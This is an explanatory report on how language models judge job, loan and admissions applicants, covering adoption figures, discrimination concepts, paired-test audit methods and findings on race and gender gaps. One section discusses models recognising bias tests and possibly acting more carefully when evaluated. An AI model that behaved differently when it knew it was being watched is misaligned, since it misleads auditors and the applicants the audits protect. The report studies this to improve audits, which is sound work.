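# Language models in hiring, lending and admissions decisions

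## How do language models judge applicants, and what counts as discrimination?

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Job applications, loan files and university applications are text, or can easily be turned into text, so the same models can sort them. The volume of applications gives organisations a reason to try this. Mujtaba and Mahapatra's survey of the research, *Fairness in AI-Driven Recruitment* (2024), notes that large employers handle thousands or even millions of applications.

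A language model may judge applicants by who they are as well as by what they have done. US law has long prohibited employers and lenders from making decisions on grounds such as race or sex, but field experiments show that employers still treat applicants differently by race. A model trained on human writing could repeat, remove or reverse this pattern.

### From application to answer

A language model can judge an applicant in very few steps. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models with a simple setup. They listed each applicant's name, schooling and past jobs in JSON, a plain-text format that labels each item, below the firm, title, location and date of a real job posting. In a separate instruction, they told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

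The model uses this text to compute a probability for each possible next word. Gao and colleagues set the "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, so that the model always produced the most likely word. Their software then searched the reply for the first "yes" or "no" and discarded replies that contained neither. They used no scoring formula and gave the model no list of duties or requirements to compare with the résumé. A real employer would probably supply such a list, but the model would receive it only as more text, and the rest of its judgement would come from what it learned in training.

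Models receive credit files and university applications in the same way. A credit file lists income, existing debts and the sum requested instead of past jobs, and a university application contains grades and an essay. The instruction and the kind of answer it calls for vary. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) put 2,484 résumés through five models and asked for an estimated salary, a ranked list of ten suitable job titles and a short written rationale. Earlier studies in their overview asked for a score, a ranking of candidates, a summary of the résumé or an email announcing the decision.

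These outputs affect decisions differently. A "no" can end an application immediately, while a summary or advice influences a reader who formally still makes the decision. Keita and colleagues also found that identical hints about gender and background affected the salary, the job list and the rationale in different ways, so an employer who checks only the yes-or-no answers learns little about the summaries.

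### Filters, embeddings and credit scores

Much of the software that sorts applicants works differently from a language model. A keyword filter, for example, looks for words the employer has listed. If the list contains "forklift licence", a résumé that mentions a "licensed forklift operator" may fail. The rule is crude, but anyone can read it and see why the résumé failed.

Software can also match applicants to jobs using embeddings. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software computes one embedding for the job advertisement and one for each résumé, then ranks the résumés by how close their embeddings are to the advertisement's. There are no instructions to adjust or written reasons to inspect. If the applicant's name is part of the text, it affects the numbers like any other word.

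To build a statistical credit score, analysts use past borrowers whose repayment record is known to fit a formula that relates items such as missed payments and outstanding debt to later default. The formula estimates each new applicant's risk, and the lender can check the predicted defaults against the real ones. A general-purpose language model that answers "approve" has not been fitted to the lender's own borrowers unless someone has trained it on them.

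### How common the practice is

Surveys tend to group all of these tools as "AI", which limits what they can show about language models. The most detailed hiring figures come from *The State of AI in HR 2026*, a report by SHRM, the US association of human resources (HR) professionals. In its December 2025 survey, 39% of respondents said their organisation used AI in HR, and 27% said it used AI in recruiting. Among organisations with at least 5,000 employees, 60% used it in HR. The most common recruiting uses, according to SHRM, are writing job postings, screening and matching résumés, and scheduling interviews, so the share that screens applicants with AI must be lower than 27%. SHRM drew its respondents from its own research panel and did not weight the answers to match employers at large. Its report also gives the sample size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another.

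Official figures are lower than SHRM's. A 2026 working paper from the US Census Bureau, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, estimates that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when larger employers are given more weight. HR is one of the 15 functions the bureau now tracks (Grundy and Breaux, 2026, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*), so at most 18% of all firms used AI in HR during that period. Much of the difference is probably because the bureau's sample includes many tiny firms, whereas SHRM surveys HR professionals, whose organisations are usually bigger.

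Commercial polls report much higher figures. Bramwell's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* reports that 79% of 1,000 hiring managers polled for the company Resume Genius said their employer used AI somewhere in hiring, and 35% said it used AI to screen or rank applications. Most likely, only a minority of employers screen with AI, but they include many of the largest, so job seekers encounter AI screening more often than a count of firms would suggest.

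The evidence on language model use in lending is only indirect. By early May 2026, 33.9% of US finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 19.8% of all firms, according to Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in finance and two other knowledge-intensive sectors. But a bank that drafts its marketing with a chatbot counts the same in these figures as one that lets a model reject borrowers, so they can't be used to estimate how many loans a model decides, or how much university admissions offices use AI.

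### The vocabulary of discrimination

A *protected characteristic* is a trait that the law forbids using as the basis for a decision. For US employment law, Mujtaba and Mahapatra list race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, disability, genetic information and being 40 or older, among others. Credit law has its own list, which includes marital status, so a lender may not refuse a loan because the applicant is unmarried.

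Deleting a protected characteristic from an applicant's file does not keep it from affecting the decision, because other details can reveal it or stand in for it. Such a detail is called a *proxy*. In 2017, Amazon abandoned a tool for rating candidates after the tool gave women's résumés lower scores. The tool had no field for sex, but Mujtaba and Mahapatra explain that it could infer sex from the colleges on the résumé, some of which admitted only women.

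An example from the same survey illustrates several of the terms. Suppose that 80 White and 40 Black people apply for a job, and the employer hires 48 White and 12 Black applicants. The *selection rate* is the share of a group's applicants who succeed, here 60% for White applicants and 30% for Black applicants. The *selection gap* is the difference between the two rates, here 30 percentage points. The *impact ratio* is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, here 0.5 for Black applicants. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

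These numbers don't show why the groups fared differently, and the reason matters in discrimination law. *Disparate treatment* means treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic. *Disparate impact* means that a neutral-looking rule or tool puts a protected group at a disadvantage without adequate justification. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) gives an example of each from suits that the federal employment regulator brought in 2019. In one, a retail chain's staff allegedly told a man that the company did not consider men for sales jobs, which would be disparate treatment. In the other, a trucking company's test of physical ability allegedly screened out women disproportionately, which could be disparate impact.

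Writers differ on how much intent disparate treatment requires. Mujtaba and Mahapatra define it as intentional. Kline and colleagues count any hiring decision that the applicant's perceived race or sex influences, whatever the motive, and note that courts can infer a motive from the difference in treatment itself. The broader definition is more workable for software, where nobody can examine a motive. It also fits the *paired test*, in which researchers submit two applications that are identical except for a cue to a protected characteristic. If the decisions differ systematically, the cue caused the difference. A gap in selection rates among real applicants is harder to interpret because their qualifications differ too.

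### How human employers compare

Economists ran paired tests on employers long before anyone ran them on language models, and researchers usually compare a model's behaviour with their results. In the best-known experiment, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago in 2001 and 2002. The jobs were in sales, clerical work, administrative support and customer service. They answered most advertisements with four invented résumés, two stronger and two weaker. In each of these pairs, they randomly gave one résumé a name common among White Americans, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a name common among African Americans, such as Lakisha Washington.

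Starting in 2019, Kline and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a much larger scale. They applied for entry-level jobs through the hiring websites of 108 very large US companies, with up to 125 vacancies per company, each in a different county. They normally sent each vacancy four pairs of applications, with one White and one Black name in each pair, and counted any contact from the employer within 30 days.

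| Experiment | Applications | Contacted, White names | Contacted, Black names | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 4,870 | 9.65% | 6.45% | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 83,643 | 25.1% | 23.0% | 0.92 |

Bertrand and Mullainathan's older experiment found a selection gap of 3.2 percentage points in favor of White names. They estimated that a White name had the same effect on callbacks as eight additional years of experience. Better credentials did not close the gap. A stronger résumé raised the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for White names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, and the smaller increase could easily be due to chance. The experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers. It also used names chosen to be distinctive, so the result may not hold for Black applicants whose names do not signal race.

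In the newer experiment, White names were again ahead, by 2.0 points in the raw data and 2.1 after adjustment for the other details on the résumé. Keita and colleagues quote the gap as 2.1, while Gao and colleagues quote 1.6 and call it a within-employer gap. That label fits badly because each vacancy received White and Black names in pairs, so the headline figure already compares people who applied to the same employer. Averaging the gap vacancy by vacancy still gives 2.0. The 1.6 figure is the gap for the experiment's baseline applicant, a man under 40 whose résumé lists no clubs, pronouns or associate degree. The same estimates imply a gap of about 3.0 for a woman with the same résumé, so 2.1 is the figure to compare with a model's average gap.

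A gap can look larger or smaller depending on whether it is given in percentage points or as a proportion. The gap of 2.1 points in this experiment is 9% of the contact rate for Black names, whereas a review of recent US experiments that Kline and colleagues cite found that White applicants typically received 36% more callbacks. Very large firms, like those in this experiment, may discriminate less, but the percentage also depends on how many applicants hear back. Two other recent experiments found similar gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points, which came to 23% and 17% because fewer applicants heard back. The choice of measure matters for models too. If a model approves 90% of one group and 88% of another, the impact ratio is 0.98, which suggests little disparity, but the model rejects the second group a fifth more often.

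Employers also vary in ways that an average doesn't show. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women. If many employers adopted the same model, they might all end up with the same bias, small or large, which an applicant could not avoid by applying elsewhere.

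The baseline measures how large employers' hiring systems, including both people and software, responded to a name. Of the 108 companies, 83 ran their application sites through outside providers, which often advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues doubt that such software explains why some companies discriminate more than others, because the racial gap varied much less between providers (a standard deviation of 0.6 points) than between companies (1.9 points).

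## How is a model tested for bias, and how far can the tests be trusted?

Researchers test language models with the same kind of paired test that economists used on employers. These tests are cheap to run. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its test costs under ten dollars per model. Many researchers have run such tests, and their results conflict, sometimes for the same model. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) notes that tests of GPT-3.5 have found discrimination both for and against women and ethnic minorities. Some of the conflict comes from how researchers build the tests.

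### From pairs to a number

A paired test starts with a base profile, such as a résumé or credit file, with no name or other sign of a protected characteristic. Researchers make copies of it and add a different cue to each, usually a name. They put each copy into the same prompt and send it to the model as a separate request. Software then extracts the decision from each reply, and the researchers compare the decisions within each pair. Gao and colleagues, who used a typical yes-or-no prompt, made four pairs for each of 6,006 real job postings, or 24,024 pairs per model.

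Pairs in which both versions succeed or both fail add nothing to the selection gap. If *n* is the number of pairs, *b* the number in which only group A's version succeeds and *c* the number in which only group B's does, then:

selection gap = 100 × (*b* − *c*) / *n*

A gap can also arise by chance. If the cue made no difference, each pair with a split decision would be as likely to favour one group as the other, like a coin toss. McNemar's test measures how far the split pairs depart from an even division:

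χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

Chance alone produces a statistic above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 pairs, 300 pairs favour only the first group's version and 200 favour only the second's, a gap of 1 percentage point in favour of the first group. The statistic is (100 − 1)² / 500, or 19.6. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large in about 1 in 100,000 tests.

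If the split pairs instead numbered 2,600 and 2,500, the gap would still be 1 point, but the statistic would fall to 1.9, well within the range of chance. More than half of the pairs would have received conflicting decisions, though, which should worry anyone relying on the model. The gap alone doesn't show this, so a good test's results also include *b* and *c*.

McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a job posting are not. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues redrew their postings at random 2,000 times, keeping each posting's pairs together, and recalculated the gap each time. They also corrected for testing fourteen models, because at a 5% threshold there is roughly an even chance that at least one of fourteen unbiased models will look biased. After they divided the threshold by fourteen, two of their racial gaps were no longer significant.

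Comparing several groups at once can also make a model look more biased than it is, as Morla and colleagues found in their own first draft. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest average scores among six groups with the gap between two repeated runs, and the first was about 2.4 times as large. Chance alone would make it about 2.25 times as large on average, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers tend to lie further apart than two random numbers do. Nearly all of the apparent bias therefore came from comparing a range across six groups with a difference between two runs.

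### What a name signals

Names are convenient for testing because they appear on almost every application, but they signal social class as well as race. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a test of résumé screening, cites the sociologist S. Michael Gaddis, who found that people associate a name less strongly with a race if it is common among highly educated mothers of that race. When Morla and colleagues asked models what their test names suggested, the models identified the intended race almost perfectly, and the social class they inferred varied with race. A model may therefore score a name lower partly because of the class it suggests. The applicant is harmed either way, but the result may not hold for Black applicants whose names suggest a wealthier background.

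Researchers can't easily balance the names they use in tests by class. Gaddis's list gives the education of the mothers who chose each name, but *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026), a study of housing recommendations, notes that the list measures only perceived race, not perceived class. A name's association with class also doesn't always affect a model's decisions. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns that a model may connect a surname with an elite university and still treat a person with that surname like everyone else.

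Other cues include pronouns, dialect and a plain statement of race or sex. Tonneau and colleagues compared cues in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026). According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the study used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues to the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the models' responses. The size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on the cue.

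Swapping names also removes differences that exist among real applicants. People from different groups tend to have attended different colleges and lived in different places, and *PopResume* (2026) objects that inserting a name at random breaks these links. A name-swapping test can therefore miss disparate impact even if it finds disparate treatment. For example, Amazon's abandoned tool, which gave lower scores to résumés that mentioned women's colleges, could have passed a test that changed only the name, because both versions would have listed the same college.

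### Does the question format change the answer?

Researchers can ask a model to rate one application, to answer yes or no, or to rank several applications side by side. A rating can reveal differences too small to change a yes to a no. A side-by-side choice can magnify a slight preference, because the model may have to pick someone even when the candidates are equally good. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of CVs, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then swapped the names. The models chose the CV with the woman's name 56.9% of the time, but when they rated the CVs one at a time, the difference in scores between men and women was negligible.

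Lukk went further and argued that switching from rating people singly to ranking them side by side could reverse the direction of bias. He gave 14 models 600 invented appeals for help with rent, medical bills or education, using names to signal four racial groups and two sexes. When the models rated each appeal singly from 1 to 5, Black claimants scored on average 0.09 points higher than White claimants, and Hispanic and Asian claimants also scored slightly higher. When the models ranked appeals side by side, Asian claimants placed on average 0.067 places below White claimants. Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 places below, which could be due to chance, and Black claimants did neither better nor worse than White claimants.

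These effects are small. In a third task, where the models divided $10,000 among the claimants, people who had lost money through no fault of their own received $469 more than people who had caused their own problems, a much larger gap than any by race or sex. The reversal still matters because it would explain why earlier tests disagreed. It would also mean that an employer who tests a model with ratings learns little about how it ranks.

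Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether the reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. They took twelve name-free profiles for each field from AgentFairBench and combined them with 40 names. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated the profiles, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked them in groups of four, with ties allowed. Including follow-up experiments, they made 40,726 requests.

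The researchers planned 36 comparisons of Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White names, and of women's names against men's, in three fields and three formats. None was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. In yes-or-no hiring decisions, the selection rate was 0.2 points higher for White names than for Black names, with a 95% interval from 0.5 points higher for White names to 0.2 points higher for Black names. The reversal did not appear in any field.

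A test may also find nothing because it isn't sensitive enough. To check this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted artificial disparities in the medical rankings. Their analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 standard deviations as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It could not reliably distinguish disparities of 0.10 or less from zero, and the effects in dispute are in that range.

The stronger evidence comes from equivalence tests, which check whether the data rule out an effect as large as a limit chosen in advance, whereas an ordinary significance test checks whether an effect differs from zero. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's published effects as the limits. Their first hiring rankings were too few for a conclusive result, so they collected 12,000 more ranked positions, which lowered the upper bound on the penalty for Black names to 0.052 places.

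| Field | Rating gap, Black names ahead (95% interval) | Advantage of 0.090 points ruled out in ratings? | Penalty of 0.067 places ruled out in rankings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 0.047 points (0.002 to 0.092) | Yes, by the equivalence test | Yes |
| Lending | 0.045 points (0.016 to 0.074) | Yes | No |
| Emergency medicine | 0.003 points (−0.015 to 0.021) | Yes | No |

The lending result does not rule out small differences in treatment. Black names received slightly higher ratings than White names, a difference that would be significant on its own but did not meet the stricter threshold for 36 comparisons. A small rating advantage is therefore quite plausible. In rankings, the smallest penalty the researchers could expect to detect was 0.132 places, about twice the size of Lukk's, so they could have missed a penalty like his. The models approved 56% of the loan applications, with no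 significant gap, but the study gives a detection limit for yes-or-no decisions only in hiring, where it was about 0.47 points.

All of the lending evidence also rests on twelve invented credit files with names as the only cue. The models did not set interest rates, and the main comparisons did not vary where the borrower lived. Because the models could give tied ranks, the study does not show whether forcing them into a strict order would produce a reversal. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's charity appeals on their five models, both of his effects had the same direction as before, but neither was distinguishable from zero. His result may be partly due to the appeals themselves.

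### Position on the list

The order of the candidates had the largest effect that Vohra and Ravikiran measured. The first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places on average, about twice the largest effect of race or sex in the rankings, although the estimates are too uncertain to establish that order matters more. Most of the models Rozado tested also favoured the first candidate, often substantially. When he replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", several models slightly favoured A.

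If a model prefers the first candidate listed, a test that always puts White names first would make that preference look like racial bias. Researchers can cancel this effect by putting each group in every position equally often. Employers rarely have a reason to shuffle their lists, and one who sorts applicants alphabetically could give those whose names come early in the alphabet an advantage in every search.

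Testers must balance the quality of the applications in the same way. In one experiment with a reworded prompt, Vohra and Ravikiran found average ratings of 3.01 for Black names and 3.43 for White names. They then found that a fault in their schedule had assigned the Black names to weaker applications. When the applications were shared out equally, the apparent bias disappeared, with averages of 3.23 for Black names and 3.17 for White names.

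### When the model recognises the test

Four résumés that differ only in names signalling four different races look like a test of bias. If a model detects the test and responds more carefully than usual, the results will understate its bias in ordinary use.

Lukk found a pattern that fits this worry. When the appeals differed only in the claimants' names, the typical model divided the $10,000 equally every time. He then disguised the comparison by giving each name a different story, and balanced names and stories across the whole set to still isolate the effect of race. Equal splits almost disappeared, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121. Some of that rise may be noise, because he averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of direction, so random differences could not cancel out.

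Lukk accepts that the models may simply have treated identical claims identically, as they should, but counters that they seldom split the money equally when the appeals differed only in the cause of the hardship. The cause, however, is a plausible reason to give someone more, unlike a name. Vohra and Ravikiran used a better control, comparing applications that differed only in a hobby or in the name of a comparable neighbourhood. The models ranked all of these as ties, just as they did when only race varied, so the ties were not a special response to race.

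They also showed the models their earlier requests and asked what each one had been for. When they answered in their own words, the models described 89% of the obvious racial comparisons as tests of fairness or bias, but also 89% of the comparisons that varied only a hobby or neighbourhood. For the disguised racial comparisons, the figure was 2%. It rose to 70% when the question was multiple choice and the options included a fairness test. But the share was 74% for disguised sets with no racial contrast, so most of those answers probably came from the wording of the question.

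The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, and measured bias fell sharply. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they remark that they are being tested. The two findings are compatible, since a note in the prompt may work as an instruction to be careful, while a model's own remark adds no new instruction.

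*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) sets out a simpler explanation. Many standard bias tests appear in models' training data, so models may give the answers they learned for such text without recognizing it as a test. In both cases, someone choosing a model can address the problem by testing it on varied applications that resemble the ones it will handle.

### Chains of models

An organisation may divide a decision into steps. One model call might summarise a résumé, another score it and a third recommend whom to interview. Researchers call each of these an agent. A paired test of one agent can miss bias that develops as the agents use each other's output.

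Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, studied how bias spreads through groups of five agents predicting income, reoffending and hospital readmission. They replaced some of the agents' answers with openly sexist ones and measured the effect on the final decisions. In a chain, where each agent reads only the previous one's answer, a single replacement could shift the gap between men and women in correctly identified cases by up to 70 percentage points. When every agent read all the others' answers and the majority decided, the largest shift was 25 points, even with four of the five answers replaced.

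Sometimes the gap barely changed even though many decisions did. For one model, replacing the answer of the fourth agent in a chain altered up to 20% of the final decisions. Agents also sometimes rejected the sexist argument in their written reasons but reversed their decision anyway, so an auditor can't rely on those reasons. The experiment used blatant bias and the same model in every position. It shows how bias spreads once it is present, but not how often it arises in a real hiring system.

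Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, looked for bias that arises without such interference. They had four agents in turn divide probabilities among three people from different groups, with each agent reading the reasoning of those before it. In tests of eight older models, such as GPT-4o, the probabilities became more unequal along the chain. The study's measure counts any growing confidence in one person as bias, whatever the reason, so it probably overstates discrimination. But they also found overall preferences for younger people, women and Black people.

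For lending, the closest evidence comes from Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*. They had groups of three different models discuss credit risk and income, and measured the gap in prediction accuracy between men and women. In one income experiment, the gap was about 11 percentage points for each member alone and over 13 for the group. Another group did better than any of its members. Discussion usually reduced bias slightly, but in extreme cases it increased bias as much as tenfold on some measures. A tenfold increase can start from a tiny gap, but the members' separate results did not predict the group's.

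Splitting a decision among several agents does not always change the amount of bias. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (Arslan, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine in a simulated hospital, using GPT-4o-mini. Patients who differed only in a demographic detail received different outcomes in 6.9% of pairs with the single agent and 6.1% with the team, a difference that chance could easily explain. The team included agents that audited the others' decisions. When the auditors had too little capacity, they reviewed only 65.6% of the biased cases, and 43.8% of the biased outcomes went unnoticed. An organisation that uses several agents therefore needs to run the paired test on the whole system, from application to final decision, and on any reviewing agents at the workload they will face.

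### How long a result lasts

Even a sound test describes a model only as it was when tested. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had models decide how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed in gender, origin and university, and repeated the test over 13 months. Of the four models in the first round, providers retired two within a year and withdrew a third from the service he used. The fourth kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth. The successor models shared that preference, though its strength and form varied. Providers gave at most six months' notice of such changes, and sometimes none, while New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool for up to a year.

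## Do models treat résumés differently by race and gender?

The findings of the first audits of résumé screening by language models differed on which groups were disadvantaged. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan ranked résumés with embedding models. The models favoured White names in 85% of comparisons and disadvantaged Black men most, according to Kitahara and Yamaguchi's *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026). They favoured women's names in only 11.1% of cases, according to an overview of the field by Keita and colleagues. For *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024), Armstrong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 score résumés under 32 different names and found biases that followed stereotypes. Gaebler and colleagues found only moderate racial and gender differences when models assessed applicants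 for teaching jobs.

*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two résumé-screening studies that got conflicting results from the same version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, while the other found neither but did find discrimination by pregnancy status and political affiliation. Gao and colleagues criticise the second study for using résumés that differed in education and experience, which makes the effect of a name hard to isolate.

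### Callbacks from fourteen models

Gao and colleagues' own test avoids that problem because the two applications in each of its 24,024 pairs differed only in the name. The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, recommended callbacks for White names more often by 2.12 percentage points, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. Because the model recommended a callback for 91% of applicants, that gap produced an impact ratio of about 0.98. The model also rejected applicants with Black names roughly a quarter more often than those with White names.

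Seven of the thirteen later models significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and chance could explain the gaps in the other six. The researchers also compared men with women in thirteen of the models, using 48,048 pairs for each. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while nine later models clearly favoured women. In the table, an asterisk marks a gap that chance could explain, allowing for the number of models tested.

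| Model | Racial gap, in points | Gender gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2.12, White names ahead | 1.92, men ahead |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.14, Black names ahead* | 0.11, men ahead* |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.16, Black names ahead* | 0.53, women ahead |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.16, Black names ahead* | 0.68, women ahead |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.35, Black names ahead* | 5.80, women ahead |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.37, Black names ahead* | 0.03, women ahead* |
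| Grok-4.1-fast | 0.40, Black names ahead* | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61, Black names ahead | 1.85, women ahead |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67, Black names ahead | 0.18, women ahead* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.70, Black names ahead | 0.41, women ahead |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04, Black names ahead | 2.12, women ahead |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 1.04, Black names ahead | 0.63, women ahead |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.60, Black names ahead | 0.67, women ahead |
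| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.01, Black names ahead | 0.84, women ahead |

Most of these gaps are small by the usual regulatory standard. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which called back only 25% of applicants overall. It called back about 28% of women and 22% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79, just below the warning level of 0.8.

Some models with no significant racial gap still make different decisions about two versions of the same applicant in many cases. GPT-oss-120b accepted one version and rejected the other in 11.7% of pairs.

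Gao and colleagues describe their result as a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023. Size also seems to matter, since Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B had the largest racial gap and its larger Llama-3.3-70B had no statistically significant one. GPT-oss-120b called back 13% of applicants in the racial test and 45% in the gender test, and the paper does not explain the difference. The prompt also gave very little context. A study by Karvonen and Marks that Keita and colleagues cite found gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female applicants once the prompt included realistic context.

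### Did post-training cause the reversal?

Developers first train a language model on a large amount of text, which is called pretraining. In *post-training*, they teach it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo still reproduced the bias in its pretraining text, that later post-training led models to favor Black and female applicants, and that better techniques have since brought some of those models back to neutrality. They tested only finished models, so they could not check this explanation.

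As support, they note that models that favour Black names also tend to favour women, as we would expect if both preferences had a common cause. The evidence for this pattern is weak. The correlation between the race and gender gaps is about 0.3 across the thirteen models tested for both, and it falls to roughly zero when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) tested ten openly available models more directly, each before and after post-training. The models chose which of two applicants to call back for a vacancy, in 760 such pairings across 76 occupations that usually require a bachelor's degree. The researchers changed one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age, and put that applicant first in half the trials.

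On average, post-training moved the models towards Black applicants and women by 1.1 to 1.5 points. Nearly all of the racial shift came from two models, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4. Their base versions had favoured White applicants by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and their finished versions were within about a point of neutral. Excluding Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3 reduced the average shift towards women from 1.1 to 0.5 points, but it remained significant.

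Post-training can therefore remove a large bias against Black applicants. But Gao and colleagues' explanation requires that it routinely push models past neutrality on race, and these results give little support for that. All ten models date from 2025 or later, so testing them can't establish what changed between 2023 and 2024.

### Race and gender combined

Averages by race or gender alone can hide differences between groups such as Black men and Black women. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 invented résumés for 20 entry-level jobs on a scale from 0 to 100. Black applicants scored only 0.07 points lower than White applicants on average. But compared with White men, Black women scored 0.38 points higher, White women scored 0.22 points higher, and Black men scored 0.30 points lower.

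Differences this small can still change decisions. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average drop of 0.3 points could mean that about one Black man in sixteen lost five points. Some of those men would fall below an employer's cutoff. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of applicants reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than White men with similar qualifications. White women were 1.4 points more likely to pass than White men, and Black women were 1.7 points more likely.

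The researchers later tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3-70b. All of them scored women higher than men, according to the researchers' VoxDev article, *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025). The article is inconsistent about how many models penalized Black men, giving the number first as "most models" and later as all five.

These findings are hard to reconcile with those of Gao and colleagues, who found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men. The two teams used different résumés and prompts, and one asked for a score while the other asked for a yes or no. Any of these differences could explain the conflict. Gao and colleagues also did not report racial gaps separately for men and women, so an advantage for Black women could conceal a penalty for Black men in their results too.

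### Salary estimates

Keita and colleagues asked models about pay. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with a man's and a woman's version for White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Arab and Native American applicants. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns, a line about affiliations and a few descriptive phrases that matched gender stereotypes. For example, one résumé became both Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" professional and "technical lead".

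Five models estimated a salary for every résumé version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert with fairness training. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions than for the female versions, by $756 to $2,715 (0.98% to 2.82%). In eight of the ten, the gap was wider when the model was instructed to judge by the name only, although it still received the whole résumé.

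Racial differences in pay were less consistent. When the models acted as recruiters, 19 of 30 comparisons between groups were significant for GPT-3.5, but none were for Llama. On average, Asian versions received the highest pay estimates, and White and Native American versions the lowest. In a separate check, models most often failed to recognise these same two groups, and identified White versions as White in only 8% of answers. The order may therefore partly reflect how clearly each version signalled a minority background.

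The main experiment can't show whether the gender gap came from the name or from the descriptive phrases. To find out, Keita and colleagues swapped these parts in 300 of the résumés, pairing a man's name, title and pronouns with the female-coded wording in some and doing the reverse in others. GPT-3.5 was no longer available by then, so they tested the other four models. The table gives the effect of each part on the salary estimate. Positive numbers mean a higher estimate for the male version, and an asterisk marks effects that chance could explain.

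| Model | Recruiter: name, title, pronouns | Recruiter: wording | Senior expert: name, title, pronouns | Senior expert: wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41%* | 1.03% | −0.19%* | 1.49% |
| DeepSeek | 1.47% | 1.03% | 0.45%* | 1.51% |
| Llama | 1.33% | 2.34% | 1.99% | 1.68% |
| Mistral | 1.19% | 2.48% | 0.47%* | 2.85% |

Male-coded wording raised the estimate in all eight cases, regardless of the applicant's name, while a man's name, title and pronouns raised it in four of the eight. The models' written recommendations also used warmer and less assertive adjectives for the female versions, largely because of the inserted wording.

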